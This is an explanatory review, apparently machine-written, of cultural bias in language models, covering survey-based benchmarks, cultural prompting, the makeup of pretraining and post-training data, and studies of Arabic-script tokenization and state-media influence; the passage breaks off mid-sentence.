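# Cultural bias that language models inherit from their training text, and how well cultural prompting corrects it

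## What cultural bias in a language model is, and what cultural prompting tries to do

A language model is culturally biased when its answers are systematically closer to the values, customs or references of some societies than to those of others. In cultural prompting, the simplest attempt to correct this bias, the user tells the model to answer as someone from a named country or culture would. Researchers have studied both mostly by giving models the same questionnaires that pollsters give to people.

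One of the standard questions concerns authority. Would greater respect for authority in the near future be a good thing, a bad thing, or would you not mind? Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put it to several GPT models from the company OpenAI and asked for a bare number: 1 for good, 2 for "don't mind", 3 for bad. In one version of the prompt, the line above the question names no country:

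> You are an average human being responding to the following survey question.

In the other version that line opens differently (here with Jordan filled in), and everything after the opening stays the same:

> You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan …

The reply to the prompt without a country is the model's default answer. The line with Jordan in it is a cultural prompt.

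Answers to this question differ sharply between countries. In Jordan in 2014, 86% of those who answered called more respect for authority a good thing and 2% called it a bad thing, according to raw counts from the World Values Survey (2021). In Japan in 2019, the World Values Survey (2023) counted 2% for good and 81% for bad. A model that replies 3 (a bad thing) matches most Japanese respondents but almost no Jordanian ones.

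### What a language model is, and what the prompt changes

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word fragment is to come next in a text. To write, it picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In the authority example, the model assigns probabilities to "1", "2" and "3" based on the whole prompt. Tao and colleagues used a setting that makes the model almost always return the most likely of these. Other researchers record the probabilities, or ask the same question many times and count the replies.

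The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large collection of text, much of it web pages. The resulting base model does little except continue text, so it may well follow a survey question with another survey question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on people's judgements about which of two replies is better, and, for recent models, on worked reasoning. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, describe both stages for a model from the AI company Anthropic. Most of its pretraining text was in English. The people who judged its replies were mainly North Americans, with demographics close to the US census. Post-training also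 used a short list of written principles, some of which encouraged perspectives from outside the US. The researchers could not tell beforehand which way this mixture would push the model's opinions.

A cultural prompt changes only the model's input, not its training. Putting "Jordan" in the prompt makes answers associated with Jordan in the training text more likely. The prompt can therefore draw only on associations the model already has, including those from what outsiders wrote about Jordanians. But it takes one sentence and no extra data, whereas fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) needs both data and computing power. A model's steerability is how reliably a prompt moves its answers to those of the population the prompt names. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) list steerability among the assumptions that researchers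 in this field have tended to make.

### Values, knowledge and free choice

People use "cultural bias" for at least three things, and a model can have one of them without the others.

The authority question is about values, that is, about whose answers the model's answers resemble. Most research on cultural prompting measures this.

Uneven knowledge of cultures is a separate problem. A model may describe American weddings accurately but make mistakes about Jordanian ones. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in English how much an average Japanese person values time for personal or home life. It answered "of utmost importance" and explained that *ikigai* is a Japanese concept of work-life balance, though the word means something nearer to a reason for living. When asked the same question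 in Japanese, it answered "of moderate importance".

Cultural bias can also appear in the details a model chooses when the prompt leaves them open. When a user asks for a short story about a family dinner and names no place, the model still has to choose the family's names, the food and the town. If thousands of such stories have American names and American food, that is a cultural bias too, and a values questionnaire would not detect it.

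A model can know facts about a culture without reflecting its attitudes. For example, it could describe the fasting rules of Ramadan correctly and still rate divorce as a Dutch respondent would. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 published tests. Some treat culture as facts, some as shared attitudes, and some as behavior in a particular situation, while others look for stereotypes about groups. Most of the prominent tests rely on facts and attitudes. In everyday speech "bias" suggests stereotyping, but in this report a model's default answer can be culturally biased without insulting anybody.

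### The human benchmarks

To judge whether a model's answers resemble those of people in a given country, researchers need a record of how people there answered. They usually use the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, the European Values Study. Academic teams interview a national sample in each country, in waves several years apart, and repeat many of the questions. Tao and colleagues used 393,536 individual responses collected from 112 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. They placed models and countries together on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, a two-axis chart based on ten of the survey questions.

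The samples are large in total but modest per country. The European Values Study's *new dataset versions* gives more than 156,000 respondents for the latest joint wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022, while Japan's 2019 sample had 1,353 people. The World Values Survey began its next wave in January 2024 and planned to run it until 2026, so a test of a current model compares it with opinions from some years ago.

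The other common yardstick comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who started from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. He described national cultures by dimensions, of which there are now six:

- power distance: how far people accept that power is unequal
- individualism, as against loyalty to a group
- uncertainty avoidance: discomfort with ambiguous situations
- masculinity: competition and achievement, as against care and quality of life
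- long-term orientation
- indulgence, as against restraint

The current questionnaire has 24 questions, four to a dimension. As Cao and colleagues set it out, the score on a dimension is

S = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

where the Qs are the scores on the four questions, the λs are fixed weights, and C is a constant that shifts the scores into a convenient range. Since C is a matter of choice, a score of 60 means nothing alone. What carries information is the difference between two countries scored with the same C.

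Both measures cover values but not food, dress or manners. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), which also uses Hofstede's questionnaire, gives the usual reason: it treats values as constant and practices and symbols as always changing. *Against 'softmaxing' culture* (2025) rejects the premise that culture stays fixed enough to measure, and proposes asking *when* something is culture before asking what culture is.

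WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Psychologists coined the term for the people who take part in most psychology experiments, and in work on language models it has become shorthand for the populations that default answers resemble. The label is loose. Japan fits every part of it except "Western", and is at the opposite end from Jordan on the authority question.

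All of these benchmarks give national averages. When the World Values Survey (2023) asked people in Egypt in 2018 about greater respect for authority, 831 said it would be a good thing, 190 said they would not mind, 75 said it would be a bad thing, and 104 did not know or gave no answer. Scoring the three opinions from 1 (good) to 3 (bad) gives a mean of 1.31, compared with 2.79 in Japan. These averages are enough to show that the two publics differ, and they would also show if a model's answers missed in the same direction for dozens of countries. They do not show what a particular Egyptian thinks or who the 75 people who objected are.

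AlKhamissi and colleagues object that a country is not the same thing as a culture. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a standard values questionnaire to more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure, demographic groups within one culture differed by 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures, so knowing someone's country was only slightly more informative than knowing, say, their age group.

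### Why a default is not wrong in itself

Any reply to the authority question agrees with some people and disagrees with others. This includes the neutral-looking "Don't mind", which only 12% of the Jordanians, 16% of the Egyptians and 17% of the Japanese chose. A gap between a model's answers and a country's therefore does not by itself show that the model is at fault. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of safety training and cultural knowledge, explicitly takes no position on whether models should match the surveys it uses.

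There are sometimes good reasons for a model not to match a country's opinions. One of the ten questions behind the cultural map asks how justifiable homosexuality is. In a country where most people answer "never", a model that gives the same answer describes public opinion accurately, but many people would object to that answer as advice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem for any model that reproduces opinions in proportion to how common they are, because it also reproduces the harmful ones.

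A model's default cultural perspective causes problems when people mistake it for someone else's. An analyst who asks how the public in Jordan will take a new policy may get, without warning, an answer typical of some other public. Someone in Cairo might also have a model draft an email. Tao and colleagues worry that such text may express more trust in strangers, or more support for gender equality, than the sender meant to convey, and that colleagues will read it as the sender's own view. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model that cannot move off its default is of little use to people who do not share it. On this view, a default is acceptable if the model can switch to another perspective when the user needs one and represent that perspective accurately.

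### Three standards for judging a correction

"The right place" has three meanings in this literature, and a cultural prompt can succeed by one and fail by another.

*Match on averages* means that the model's typical answer equals the country's average answer. The Jordanian mean on the authority question was 1.16, so a model with the Jordan prompt that replies 1 every time misses by only 0.16 on a scale from 1 to 3. Cultural distance measures this match on two axes at once, as the straight-line distance on the cultural map between a model's answers and a country's average.

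*Match on distribution* means that the model's answers, taken together, vary as much as the people do and in the same way. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group of people: the model M should give each answer about as often as the humans H do. By this standard the model that always replies 1 does worse. Its shares are 100, 0 and 0, against 86, 12 and 2 in Jordan. Half the sum of the gaps, a measure called total variation distance, comes to 14 percentage points. For Egypt, leaving out those who gave no opinion, it comes to 24.

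Real cases can be much further off. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When asked how someone from Russia would answer, it gave that option 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians had chosen it. The prompt moved the model's answer in the right direction, but much too far. Results like this support the advice of Sorensen and colleagues to compare whole distributions and not just average answers.

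A model can match the overall distribution of answers perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

*Match on the task* means that the model's advice, text or choices suit the country in real work. Tao and colleagues caution that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday use. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out that a test can look cross-cultural while covering only a narrow part of culture, such as trivia or the values measured by questionnaires.

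Even for people, answers to a values questionnaire only weakly predict which values they prioritize in concrete situations. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in the questionnaire and also rank the values that should guide a response to specific situations. A person's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a situation about 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A language model translated the situational values into the questionnaire's categories, which may explain some of the weakness. But priorities also shifted a great deal with the topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions of law and social justice (0.201 to 0.153) but weighed far less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 to 0.361). A model could therefore reproduce every South Korean survey average and still give advice that most South Koreans would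 find odd.

The right standard depends on how the model will be used. A model used to rank countries only has to match their average answers, while one used to simulate a customer survey has to match the distribution of answers. A model used to draft a letter to a Jordanian ministry has to fit the culture in the letter itself, and questionnaire results are weak evidence that it will.

### The first studies

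Work on these questions in large language models began in earnest in 2022, when Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, fed GPT-3 texts from several countries, some of them at odds with majority opinion in the US. In some outputs, the values in the original text had shifted towards the dominant American ones. The study was exploratory and examined examples without scoring them. The following year, Cao and colleagues tried country prompts on ChatGPT, using Hofstede's 24 questions and five countries, with poor results. Across the six dimensions, the model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.70 for the US, 0.26 for Spain, −0.06 for Japan, −0.66 for Germany and −0.77 for China. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but with only six scores per country, a correlation would have to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant.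 The researchers also set the constant C to zero throughout, which can change the order of the six scores. The test was too small to settle much about country prompts. Durmus and colleagues used a larger set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Their model's default answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They thought the likely cause was English training text and English-language feedback. Varying the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled, which weakly suggests that the pretraining text is the cause.

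## How the origin of pretraining text shapes answers

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training text, so researchers who want to trace a cultural default to its source study similar public collections. Most of these start from Common Crawl, a web archive whose November 2026 edition alone holds 2.2 billion pages. Developers filter the archive, remove duplicates and add comparatively small amounts of books, code and reference works. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six widely used collections, including Wikipedia, with about 4.3 billion tokens (word fragments), and RefinedWeb, a filtered selection of crawled pages, with about 600 billion.

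### The languages of web text

English dominates web text, though its share depends on what one counts. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (W3Techs, 2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. Websites vary greatly in size, so these figures don't measure shares of text. FineWeb and FineWeb2, two large text collections cleaned from the same web crawls, are a better guide. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) reports that FineWeb holds over 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb2 over 3 trillion words in all other languages combined. A word is often more than one token, so the ratio of English to all other languages is somewhat below five to one.

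Many languages with tens of millions of speakers hardly appear in crawled web pages. *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-compiled report from Keenable, uses the official table for the August 2026 crawl to list 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, or roughly one page in 8,000.

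The available text in small languages is often religious. *FineWeb2* (2025) sorts its documents into 1,868 language-script pairs. In 1,320 of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects. The Bible sites are the main reason, so a model learns these languages largely from translated scripture.

Some of this may be an artifact of how web text is sorted by language. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label web text in 109 languages and used it to test eight programs that detect a text's language. Earlier tests had overestimated the programs' accuracy for many languages. For most small languages, such programs have only religious text to learn from, and at least one of them tends to pick out religious pages when it sorts the web. The programs may therefore miss secular pages in those languages.

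State and public media also supply a large share of the pretraining text in some languages. Li, Haider and colleagues matched FineWeb and FineWeb2 against a database of these outlets. The outlets supplied only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 7.8% of Belarusian pages and 5.3% of Arabic pages. Government-controlled outlets produced 83% of those Arabic pages. The mix of sources can also change when the society that produces the text has not. Among English pages from state and public media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose to 93% by mid-2025, mainly because independent broadcasters had begun to block web crawlers while most controlled ones had not.

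### Language, place of writing and place described

A page has a language, a place where it was written and a place it is about. For a British travel guide to Jordan, these are English, Britain and Jordan. When a prompt names Jordan, the model draws on text about Jordan, whoever wrote it.

The place of writing is the hardest of the three to establish. Common Crawl sorts its pages by the ending of the web address. In the 2026 crawls up to March, 29.7% of pages had a European ending, 8.9% an Asian one, 3.0% a South American one and 0.6% an African one. Another 45% ended in .com or .net, which sites anywhere can use. Only 1.6% had a North American ending, presumably because most American sites use .com. Comparisons between years are also unreliable. Europe's share fell from 22.8% in 2012 to 6.0% in 2013 and was back at 21.5% by 2017, and swings that large must come from how the crawler chose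 its pages.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They used country endings in web addresses, folder names such as /uk/ and a table of known sites, and labelled 25.6% of the documents. They compared samples of these labels with the location of the server and the region stated on the page. Even among the labels they trusted most, all three agreed for only 9.1% of pages, and all three differed for 14.4%. One example is an Egyptian recipe in Arabic that a French network delivers from a .com address. None of the three signals gives the author's location, so any statement that a certain percentage of training text "comes from" a country is a rough estimate.

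A page's language is a poor proxy for its region. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural topics in pages that share a language but not a region, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Egyptian and Moroccan pages in Arabic were 0.079 apart, and Indian and American pages in English were 0.071 apart. Random halves of a single region's pages were rarely more than 0.002 apart. The topic labels are crude, matching the human consensus on only 22% of the topics that people checked, but the regional differences remained when the researchers scrambled the labels at that error rate.

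An earlier version of the same audit shows why language should not be confused with place. Its sample included only about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have too little text on every cultural topic. The gap disappeared when the English text was restored, because much of the text from the Caribbean is in English. A collection that cut English to make room for "other cultures" would have cut Caribbean text too.

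The English collection also includes state media text in which governments present themselves to foreigners. Russian state outlets have 8.3 million pages in English and 6.2 million in all other languages together. For Qatar the figures are 3.6 million and 0.8 million. By contrast, state and public media supply 7.0% of the pages in Hausa, a West African language, but state-controlled outlets account for under 3% of those. Much of the rest of those pages probably comes from European public broadcasters with Hausa services.

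### A simplified model of default and prompted answers

The effect of all this on a model's answers is easier to follow with a formula. It is a deliberate simplification and does not describe the calculations inside a language model:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(c | question) × P(answer | c, question)

The sum runs over cultures c. P(c | question) is the weight of a culture, or how strongly the model treats the question as calling for text from that culture. P(answer | c, question) is the answer rate the model has learned for that culture. When the prompt names no country, the weights roughly follow each culture's share of the relevant text. Naming a country in the prompt moves the weight to that country but does not change the answer rate the model learned from text about it.

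Take two cultures and a yes-or-no question, with invented numbers. Culture A supplies 70% of the text, and its people say yes 80% of the time. Culture B supplies 30%, and its people say yes 30% of the time. The default is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

The default answer is 15 points too low for culture A and 35 points too high for culture B. With two cultures, the error for each is always the other's share of the text times the difference between the two (0.3 × 50 for A and 0.7 × 50 for B), so the culture that supplies more text gets the smaller error.

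If the prompt named B and the model had learned B's answer rate correctly, it would give 30%, and the error would vanish. But suppose people who write about B dwell on what makes it different, so that their text makes B's people seem to say yes only 10% of the time. Naming B would then give 10%, which shrinks the error from 35 points to 20 and reverses its direction. The same habit might make A's people seem to say yes 98% of the time, and then naming A would make the answer less accurate.

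| Culture | People who say yes | Default answer | Default error | Answer when named | Error when named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 98% | 18 points |
| B | 30% | 65% | 35 points | 10% | 20 points |

Naming a country therefore helps only where the exaggeration in text about it is smaller than the default error. For countries far from the default, answers can improve a lot even when that text exaggerates. They can barely improve for a country that supplies nearly all the text. If A's share were 95%, for example, its default error would be 2.5 points, and any larger exaggeration would make the answers less accurate.

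The example bases the default on what the people of A and B write themselves, and the prompted answers on what anyone writes about them. The pattern does not depend on this choice. If the default also used the exaggerated rates, it would be 71.6%. Naming B would then cut the error for B from 41.6 points to 20, and naming A would raise the error for A from 8.4 points to 18.

Two complications make real results harder to interpret. First, a prompt may move only part of the weight. If naming B gives it a weight of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 with A's own 80%, the answer is 24%, only 6 points off. The caricature and the prompt's partial effect largely offset each other, and this would count as a success in a test that records only the error. Second, some tests, such as those by Tao and colleagues, use a setting under which the model always returns its most likely reply. The default is then "yes", naming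 B changes it to "no", and naming A changes nothing. The harm to A remains in the probabilities but doesn't show in the replies.

In the Russian example from Durmus and colleagues, naming Russia pushed the model's answer far past real Russian opinion, which looks like a caricature of this sort. But a single example can't show that the training text was the cause, because post-training can change both the weights and the answer rates.

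### Tracing food and clothing to training documents

Researchers can check whether a model's answers about a culture come from text about that culture only if they can search the model's training text. This is possible with OLMo-7B because its pretraining collection, Dolma, is public. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, with a similar sentence for clothing. They generated 300 completions per culture and topic. A second model extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 kinds of clothing from the completions.

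The researchers then searched Dolma for documents that could have taught the model to connect each item with a culture. A document counted if the item and the culture appeared close enough to fit in the model's input together, and if it mentioned that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. If it mentioned other cultures up to twice as often, it counted only when the item and the culture were within two sentences of each other. A culture's contribution score for an item is the number of documents that counted divided by the number that contain the item. If one culture's score was far above those of the other cultures for which the model had produced the item (2.6 standard deviations above the mean), the researchers classed the item as memorized for that culture. They used a simpler rule for items that the model produced for fewer than six cultures.

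Biryani passes this test for India, while roast turkey doesn't pass it for any country. People born in eight of the countries but living in the US judged which items were typical of their culture, and the classification agreed with them fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.845 for clothing and 0.670 for food (1 is perfect). In one disagreement, the classification labeled the business suit as memorized for Japan, where suits are common but aren't traditional dress.

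Cultures that appeared in more pretraining documents had more memorized items. The rank correlation was 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorized food, but only 45 had a memorized item of clothing. When the model had little text about a culture to draw on, it used items from other cultures, for example by describing South Korean neighbors in kimonos. Items from cultures with more documents about food or clothing appeared more often in answers about other cultures (correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing).

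The larger effect was that very common items came up whichever culture the prompt named. The 98 foods and 110 kinds of clothing that appeared for at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Memorized items made up 4.1% of the food answers and 0.8% of the clothing answers, though their share of food answers ranged from 42% for Mexico to none for Trinidad. Almost all of the common clothing items appeared at least a thousand times as often in Dolma as the memorized ones. In terms of the formula, much of the weight stayed on text not tied to any particular culture, even when the prompt named one.

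How bad this is depends on whether answers should be informative or only correct. Li, Goel and colleagues call the common items uninformative but not necessarily wrong. For example, a Japanese neighbor probably is wearing a shirt. Their method measures how distinctive an item is in text, not whether it is correct, so it treats biryani for a Pakistani neighbor as borrowed from India, though Pakistanis commonly eat it too. The results do show that a model can have learned a culture's own dishes and still seldom mention them.

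All of these links are correlations. The researchers did not retrain the model with more documents about Trinidad to see whether Trinidadian dishes appeared. A culture with many web pages may also differ in other ways, such as how many of its dishes have their own names. The study covers one small model from early 2024 and a later version, which gave consistent results. Larger models may well reproduce rarer items.

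### Why Western bias can be stronger in Arabic than in English

In tests, asking in Arabic did not remove models' preference for Western culture, which suggests that a shortage of text is not the whole explanation. Naous and colleagues assembled about 20,000 names, dishes, places and other items, each linked to Arab or Western culture, and a set of Arabic sentences with a gap that only an Arab item fits. One reads, in translation, "Today's lunch is Arab, I've cooked [blank] which is very delicious". Models often preferred Western items for these gaps, and they also recognized Western items in Arabic text more reliably than Arab ones.

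Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, extended the set to 58,086 items and gave every item and sentence an English version. This allowed them to change the language and keep the content the same. They measured how often a model rated a Western item as more probable than an Arab one in a gap that called for the Arab one. The rate was lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, though food and drink remained a problem in both languages. In another test, the model had to pick the item out of a short text. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, got these percentages right:

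| | Arabic text, Arab items | Arabic text, Western items | English text, Arab items | English text, Western items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Authors | 92.6 | 90.3 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

The gap is wide for places and women's names, almost absent for food, and slightly reversed for authors. Since the sentences are translations of each other, the difference comes from the language of the text. The reason for this effect is less certain, and Naous and Xu examined four explanations.

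One factor is how often an item appears in the training text. The models' real training data are secret, so the researchers counted how often each item occurs in mC4, a public multilingual collection drawn from web crawls. Accuracy was poor for some items that occur fewer than ten times and best for those that occur between 1,000 and 100,000 times. It fell again above a million, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

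Many of these very frequent items are also ordinary words. The name of the dish *makloube* is also an adjective meaning "flipped". English capitalizes most names, which distinguishes Mark from the verb "mark", but Arabic has no capital letters. Western names written in Arabic letters rarely have another meaning. On frequent Arab place names, the largest models scored barely 70% for those that are also ordinary words and nearly 90% for the others, which is about what Llama 3.3 70B scored on Western places. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% for countries where many place names are ordinary words.

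Farsi, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish also use the Arabic script, and a multilingual model learns them together with Arabic, which adds to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Farsi word for "weight". The more often an Arab item occurred in text in these languages, the worse the models tended to do on it, especially for places and food.

The last explanation is tokenization, the step that cuts text into the fragments a model works with. The usual methods merge frequent strings, so a common word becomes a single token and a rare one stays in several pieces. If a town's name is also a common adjective, the model receives the same token for both. Models did worst on names that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. The problem was most apparent in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, with a vocabulary of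 93,000 Arabic tokens.

A model trained on no English can thus still handle Western names better than Arab ones in Arabic. The model fails to identify what the word refers to, a problem that arises before weights or portrayals matter and that the simplified formula leaves out. More Arabic text seems to help only in some areas. AceGPTv2 70B, a Llama model trained further on Arabic, did better on Arab dishes than on Western ones (88.6% against 79.5%) but still did worse on Arab places than on Western ones (78.6% against 90.0%).

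These four explanations rest on comparisons between groups of words, not on experiments. Place names that are also ordinary words may be harder to recognize for other reasons too, and isolating the effect of tokenization would require training the same model twice with different vocabularies. The tests also measure how well models recognize names and don't measure whether a model that answers in Arabic holds more Western views on topics such as divorce.

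### Experiments that change the text

Firmer evidence that training text changes models' attitudes comes from politics. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in multilingual training collections, then continued pretraining models on it. According to a summary by Li, Haider and colleagues, the models became more favorable toward the Chinese government. Because the researchers added the text themselves, they could attribute the change to it.

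*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* also reports tests of commercial models, whose training the researchers could not alter. Questions in Chinese drew more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders than the same questions in English. Models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom, a result the paper describes as correlational. The tests date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, later checked newer models and reports that they complete memorized phrases from state media substantially more often than the older models did.

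Text included with the question can have a similar effect. Li, Haider and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, and the answers shifted toward that country's claims. English-language articles, which were aimed at foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

Attitudes to a government differ from attitudes to authority, religion or family. State media repeat a few messages in fixed phrases, which may make those messages unusually easy for a model to absorb, whereas a society's views on divorce are scattered over millions of pages that rarely state them outright. The balance of cultures in pretraining text probably shapes default answers about authority, religion and family too, which is consistent with models trained on English-heavy collections giving Western answers to surveys by default. But that link is still a correlation,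 and post-training can change the answers again before a model reaches its users.

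## What later training stages add to or remove from the bias

Most people use only post-trained models, so pretraining text can explain the default answers they get only if its influence survives post-training. Developers usually begin post-training with example answers, then use preference data (pairs of a better and a worse reply) and, for recent models, reasoning data. Researchers have looked for cultural content in each kind of data and compared models before and after each stage.

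### How much of the data is about culture

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million samples from ten datasets. The labels recorded whether a sample had cultural content, as well as its subject, task, language and the place it concerned. Cultural content could be a fact about customs, a moral or political attitude, a question of manners, a stereotype, or something looser such as a price in rupees. One dataset from each training stage gave these results:

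| Dataset | Stage | Samples labeled | With cultural content |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci | Example answers | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference data | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning data | 110,000 | 0.8% |

The paper describes a steady decline in cultural share from stage to stage, though UltraFeedback has a higher share than Dolci. The paper attributes the decline mainly to a shift toward technical subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of Dolci samples and 89% of OpenThoughts samples. But this shift can't explain the whole decline, because if Dolci had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX and kept its own cultural share within each subject, its total would still be only about 26%.

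Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the labeling method. For CulturaX, the labeling model read whole documents, but for the post-training datasets it read only the prompts. A document of several thousand words is much more likely to mention a holiday or a currency than a one-line request. Labeling only prompts also misses the replies, which the model learns to imitate. This method labels a request for a short story about a family dinner as having no cultural content, whatever names and food the reply contains.

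The 65% figure is probably somewhat too high for an English-heavy pretraining mixture. Sahu and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so English was only about 12% of their CulturaX sample. Real pretraining mixtures usually contain far more English. In their data, adding other languages to English raised the share of cultural content at first and then stopped making a difference.

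The labels are also noisy. Three people labeled 100 prompts in each of several languages, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On the cultural label, agreement among the people ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. Agreement between the model and their majority label ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi, and was 0.27 in English. These figures cover seven categories, and people may agree more on whether a prompt is cultural at all. Some of the labeling rules are also debatable. Under these rules, a request to translate a book passage from Russian to Korean counts as cultural, and 95% of translation requests got a cultural label.

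None of this could explain a gap as large as 65% versus 0.8%, so the reasoning data almost certainly contains much less about culture. The figures for Dolci and UltraFeedback are less certain. Post-training data doesn't have to contain so little about culture. A multilingual community wrote the prompts for the Aya Dataset, and 68% had cultural content.

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their labels help in training. They trained Tiny Aya, a small base model, with and without the labels on a version of Dolci with translations into 66 more languages. The model trained with labels did better on NormAd, a test of whether behavior in a short story is acceptable in a given country, scoring 73.4% compared with 65.4%. It also scored six points higher on a test of stereotypes, but one point lower on a test of everyday knowledge. But when the models reasoned step by step before answering, the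 one trained with labels did worse on NormAd, scoring 64.7% compared with 68.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the labels also gave the subject, task and language of a sample, so the gains may not be due to the cultural labels. Training a finished model further on only the samples with cultural content raised its NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by five.

These tests measure knowledge and judgment about other countries, so they don't show whether a model with less cultural content in its post-training data has a more Western default.

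### Base models and their post-trained versions

A more direct approach is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same questions. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) did this with 1,320 questions in 24 languages. The questions, such as what values shape family life, didn't specify a place, and the researchers told the models to be brief and to choose the place themselves. Another model then identified the countries in each answer, and was right in 98% of the 264 cases the researchers checked.

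The first test covered eight post-trained models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. On average, 66% of the answers referred to a country where the language of the question is official. The other countries mentioned most were Japan (about 13,300 times), the United States (9,500) and India (3,900). Japan came first for five models and the US for two, and the two tied for Gemini. Even in English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the US 2,028 times.

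These results show which countries a model picks when it is free to choose, and a model that picks Japan to illustrate family life doesn't necessarily answer a values questionnaire as Japanese people do. Telling a model to choose a place may also favor countries with a distinctive image abroad. In the previous section's simplified formula, the counts roughly measure the weights, which represent how readily a model draws on text about each country.

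To find out where the preference for Japan comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight open models with their base versions, in English only. The average number of mentions rose from 148 to 341 for Japan and from 299 to 343 for the US, and they concluded that post-training pushes models toward both countries. But the base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, compared with 13 for the post-trained ones. Counting mentions per 100 answered questions changes the picture:

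| Country | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 | 26 |
| United States | 28 | 26 |
| India | 14 | 7 |

By this count, post-training nearly doubled the mentions of Japan, halved those of India, and left those of the US about the same. The comparison is imperfect because the base and post-trained models were given different prompts. To get usable answers from the base models, the researchers showed them sample answers that named two countries, and discarded replies that merely repeated those countries. When they gave the same prompt to three post-trained models, Japan and the US still ranked high.

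Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, used the same prompt for both kinds of model. They asked 44 factual questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, in 12 languages. For the 11 languages other than English, they measured

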